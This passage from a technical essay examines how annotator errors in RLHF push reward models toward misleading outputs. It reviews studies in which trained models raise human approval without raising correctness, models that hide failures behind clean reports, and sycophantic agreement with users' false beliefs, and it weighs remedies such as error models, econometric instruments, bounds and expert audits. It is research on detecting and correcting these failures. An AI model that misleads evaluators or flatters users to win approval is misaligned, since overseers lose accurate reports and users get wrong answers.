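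|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong more often than right, as expected when the median assumption fails. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the results for programs.

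How much this reveals about ordinary training is much less clear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories. The policy could therefore rarely learn the right answer, and the reward model could score arguments only on how good they sounded.

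Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it didn't improve in the original. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study.

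The original experiment is therefore good evidence that people can misjudge the outputs of a model trained on a reward that can't detect correctness, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the reward model has enough information to detect it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later paper, found a similar pattern in another setting. Preference training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but on the Marketplace benchmark it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured, including unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading.

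### Evidence on sycophancy and unstable judgments

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then used a reward model to choose the best of several ordinary samples. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and decreased on the others, as their theory predicts.

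These results concern reward models, so they don't directly measure annotators' errors. A reward model might score agreeing responses higher because its training labels favoured them, or because it generalised badly from sound labels. For a flexible Bradley-Terry model that fits the win rates, the statistic to look for in the labels is the average log-odds that annotators choose an agreeing response over a correcting one, which equals the average difference in fitted reward. If they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, the average is $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60=-0.09$. The fitted reward is then higher for correcting responses on average, even though annotators usually choose the agreeing response on most pairs.

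Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the prompt's author labels the responses, because the author may share the false belief. Developers could test this cheaply by having both the author and a stranger label the same pairs.

Other annotators may have no settled view. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in two public datasets where the same person rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person rated the same polite greeting 10, 50 and 100.

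Some of this instability depended on the prompt's wording, so the link function cannot absorb all of it as noise. When two prompts meant the same thing, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Errors that depend on wording belong in $b$, because a model can learn which wording people prefer.

The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That doesn't establish which verdict is right. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings may come from the scale, since the ratings of someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't vary much. Consistency checks also can't detect a response that misleads the same people every time.

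*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers another source of error, changes in an annotator's state during the work. The effects of tiredness mostly average into the link function if pairs arrive in random order, but not if the hardest pairs always come last.

### Can small errors ruin the learned reward?

The answer depends on the kind of error allowed. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study rewards inferred from demonstrations, where an algorithm works out what a person was trying to achieve from how they performed a task. The algorithm assumes a model of how people act given their reward. The paper measures that model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities.

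They prove a negative result for continuous actions. For any assumed model, any dataset and any tolerance above zero, there is a possible human who stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation and would most likely produce exactly that dataset. Yet this human's true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value. The proof changes the human's behaviour only at the actions in the dataset. In their illustration, one range of actions becomes a billion times more likely under certain rewards, but the range is so narrow that the overall distribution barely changes.

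Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The construction also doesn't directly apply to preference labels, because with only two possible choices, a large change can't be hidden in a narrow range of actions.

Their positive result requires both the true and assumed log-probabilities to be strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$, with curvature at least $c$. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{true behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour})\big],$$

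where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter vector and $\theta^*$ the true one. The bound is linear in the divergence, but it limits the squared error. Take a nearly even preference pair with a logistic link, where $c$ is about 1/4. If annotators overrate one response by 0.2, the divergence is only about 0.005, but the fitted reward difference is off by 0.2. Halving that error requires a quarter of the divergence.

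This bound has two limits when applied to reward models. First, a preference label carries no information about features on which the two responses are equal, so the curvature condition fails for individual labels once the reward has several weights. The condition would have to use curvature averaged over many pairs instead. Second, the divergence is an average over the data already collected. In the example where 2% of responses are misleading, if annotators choose correctly 30% of the time on the affected pairs instead of the assumed 70%, the average divergence is only 0.013, even though training moves the policy to the misleading responses.

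Hong and colleagues ran experiments that support the positive result for demonstrations. In small navigation tasks, they simulated people who underestimate randomness or undervalue future rewards. They also collected demonstrations from ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. In each case, a more accurate model of the human gave a more accurate reward, with no sudden failures.

### Modelling the annotator's error

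Some methods add an error term to the preference model, but that term can't be estimated from the labels alone without further assumptions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives every label its own error $\delta_i$ inside the logistic function and penalises $\kappa|\delta_i|$, so that most errors are zero. Solving for $\delta_i$ shows that the size of each label's loss gradient with respect to the reward difference is at most $\kappa$, compared with up to 1 in the Bradley-Terry fit. This cap helps with isolated mistakes, but if most labels on similar outputs are wrong, they still outweigh the correct ones.

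The theory has the same limitation. The bound on the squared error includes a term proportional to the share of corrupted labels, so it approaches zero only if that share does. This condition fails if the policy keeps producing responses that mislead the annotator.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) let the probability $\varepsilon$ of a flipped label depend on the responses' lengths, their predictability under the language model, and their fitted rewards. They prove that their loss recovers the right policy if the flip probabilities are correct. But if a response wins 30% of its comparisons with another, annotators may have preferred it 30% of the time with no flips, or 90% of the time with three quarters of the labels flipped. Both cases produce the same win rate, so only the assumed formula for $\varepsilon$ can distinguish them.

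Another approach is to model what annotators believe they are seeing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that evaluators thought was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know about this mistaken belief, they can interpret the evaluators' approval as approval of grasping rather than of what the hand did.

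In the software example, annotators rate a clean report 1.6 above an open failure. Developers who know that annotators assume an 80% chance of success can divide 1.6 by 0.8 to recover the true difference of 2 between success and failure. This works only if hidden and open failures are equally bad. If hiding the error does extra harm, that one number can't determine both the difference between success and open failure and the size of the extra harm. Lang and Forré characterise this ambiguity and show that it vanishes when annotators' beliefs about the observations vary enough to cover all combinations of relevant features. They propose using language models to build approximate belief models, but their paper is theoretical.

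Removing a known bias is easier. In the example where agreeing responses occasionally score 4, Shapira and colleagues' formula would subtract 0.30 from every agreeing response at $\lambda=1$, which keeps their share at the original 50%. This correction needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. *RRM* (2024) instead adds training data designed to stop a reward model from relying on irrelevant features, which raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Neither method helps with a flaw that nobody has noticed.

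### Remedies from econometrics

Economists often face errors correlated with the features they study. They commonly use an instrument, a variable that changes the feature but has no other effect on the choice. Blundell and Powell's 2004 control-function method adapts this to binary choices. It predicts the feature from the instrument, then adds the unexplained part to the choice model as a control.

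For preference labels, developers could choose responses at random and have editors rewrite them in a more confident tone without changing the content. The random assignment would be the instrument. But the method would estimate how much a confident tone increases approval, including any undeserved increase. To recover the true reward, developers would have to assume that tone has no value of its own and subtract its effect.

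A more useful instrument would change the annotator's error without changing the response. For example, developers could randomly give annotators either three or thirty minutes per pair. In the earlier pair, A is better by 0.5 but annotators overrate B by 0.9, so the perceived difference is −0.4. If the longer review halves the error, the perceived difference rises to 0.05. Doubling 0.05 and subtracting −0.4 gives the true difference, 0.5. This calculation requires knowing that the error halves and assumes that extra time doesn't change the noise, which sets the scale of the fitted rewards. Without those assumptions, the experiment still shows which preferences weaken under longer review.

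Lewbel's special-regressor method of 2000 uses a variable $v$ that adds a known amount to the reward difference, varies independently of the annotator's error and has a wide enough range to reverse any choice. In principle, this could be a randomly chosen payment for picking the first response. If $v$ is uniform between $-L$ and $L$, and $y$ is 1 when the annotator picks the first response, then

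$$2L\,\big(\Pr(y=1)-\tfrac12\big)=\text{average perceived reward difference}.$$

This could recover average utility when tastes are lopsided, which isn't possible with ordinary labels. The estimate would still include $b$ unless developers also had an instrument unrelated to the annotator's error. Paying annotators to give particular answers would make it hard to know whether they were still judging quality.

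Bounds ask for less. Horowitz and Manski derived bounds for contaminated data in 1995, and the same reasoning applies here. If a response wins a share $q$ of labels and at most a share $h$ of annotators are misled in either direction, its win rate among the others lies between

$$\frac{q-h}{1-h}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{q}{1-h},$$

with limits of 0 and 1. A response that wins 70% of labels is therefore the better one if $h$ is below 40%, provided the remaining annotators satisfy the median assumption. One that wins 55% needs $h$ below 10%. Developers could keep only the pairs that pass this test and leave the rest unordered. They would need repeated labels and a limit on $h$ that applies to the outputs in question, since an average over easy outputs could be far too low.

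Nobody appears to have fitted a reward model to human preference labels with instruments, control functions, a special regressor or contamination bounds. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) take a related approach in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, where they treat reward modelling as a causal problem and contrast the assumptions needed for reliable generalisation with common ways of collecting data. Randomising review time seems the most practical place to start, because it only requires changing the labelling schedule.

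### Auditing with experts

The most direct way to learn about $b$ is to have experts check some pairs without a tight time limit. Suppose developers want to know whether the majority choice on a certain kind of output is right 55% of the time or no better than chance. A one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.5+0.842\times\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 616$$

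pairs. The annotators pass if they agree with the experts on at least 329. With 400 pairs, 55% is exactly two standard errors above chance, so a test with that cutoff would miss the difference half the time. At ten minutes per pair, 616 pairs take about 100 hours of expert time.

The median assumption applies to individual pairs, so it can fail on some of them even when annotators pass an overall audit. If annotators are right 80% of the time on nine tenths of pairs and 20% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is still 74%. Developers should audit suspicious groups separately, such as answers that agree with the user or programs too complex to read quickly. They should also audit the current policy's highest-scoring outputs as a separate group, because training concentrates misleading responses there.

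Experts make mistakes too. If they are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent of the annotators' errors, annotators who are 55% accurate will agree with them 54% of the time, and the audit needs about 960 pairs. If the same responses mislead both groups, agreement will be high and the audit won't detect the problem. Experts therefore need information that annotators lack, such as the full source text, a complete set of tests or a record of what the AI system actually did.

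Planted errors are a cheaper check, but annotators who catch all of them may still miss errors that model training has made hard to see. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies the use of planted errors to reward annotators for verifying AI output carefully, and notes that annotators may learn to recognise planted errors that differ too much from natural ones.

An audit also goes out of date when the policy changes. Repeating it after each round of training would show whether annotators are becoming less reliable. At the same error rates as before, detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% takes about 280 expert-checked pairs per round. If accuracy falls, collecting more ordinary labels on the new outputs would reinforce the mistake, so developers should stop training against that reward model until annotators have better tools or more time.
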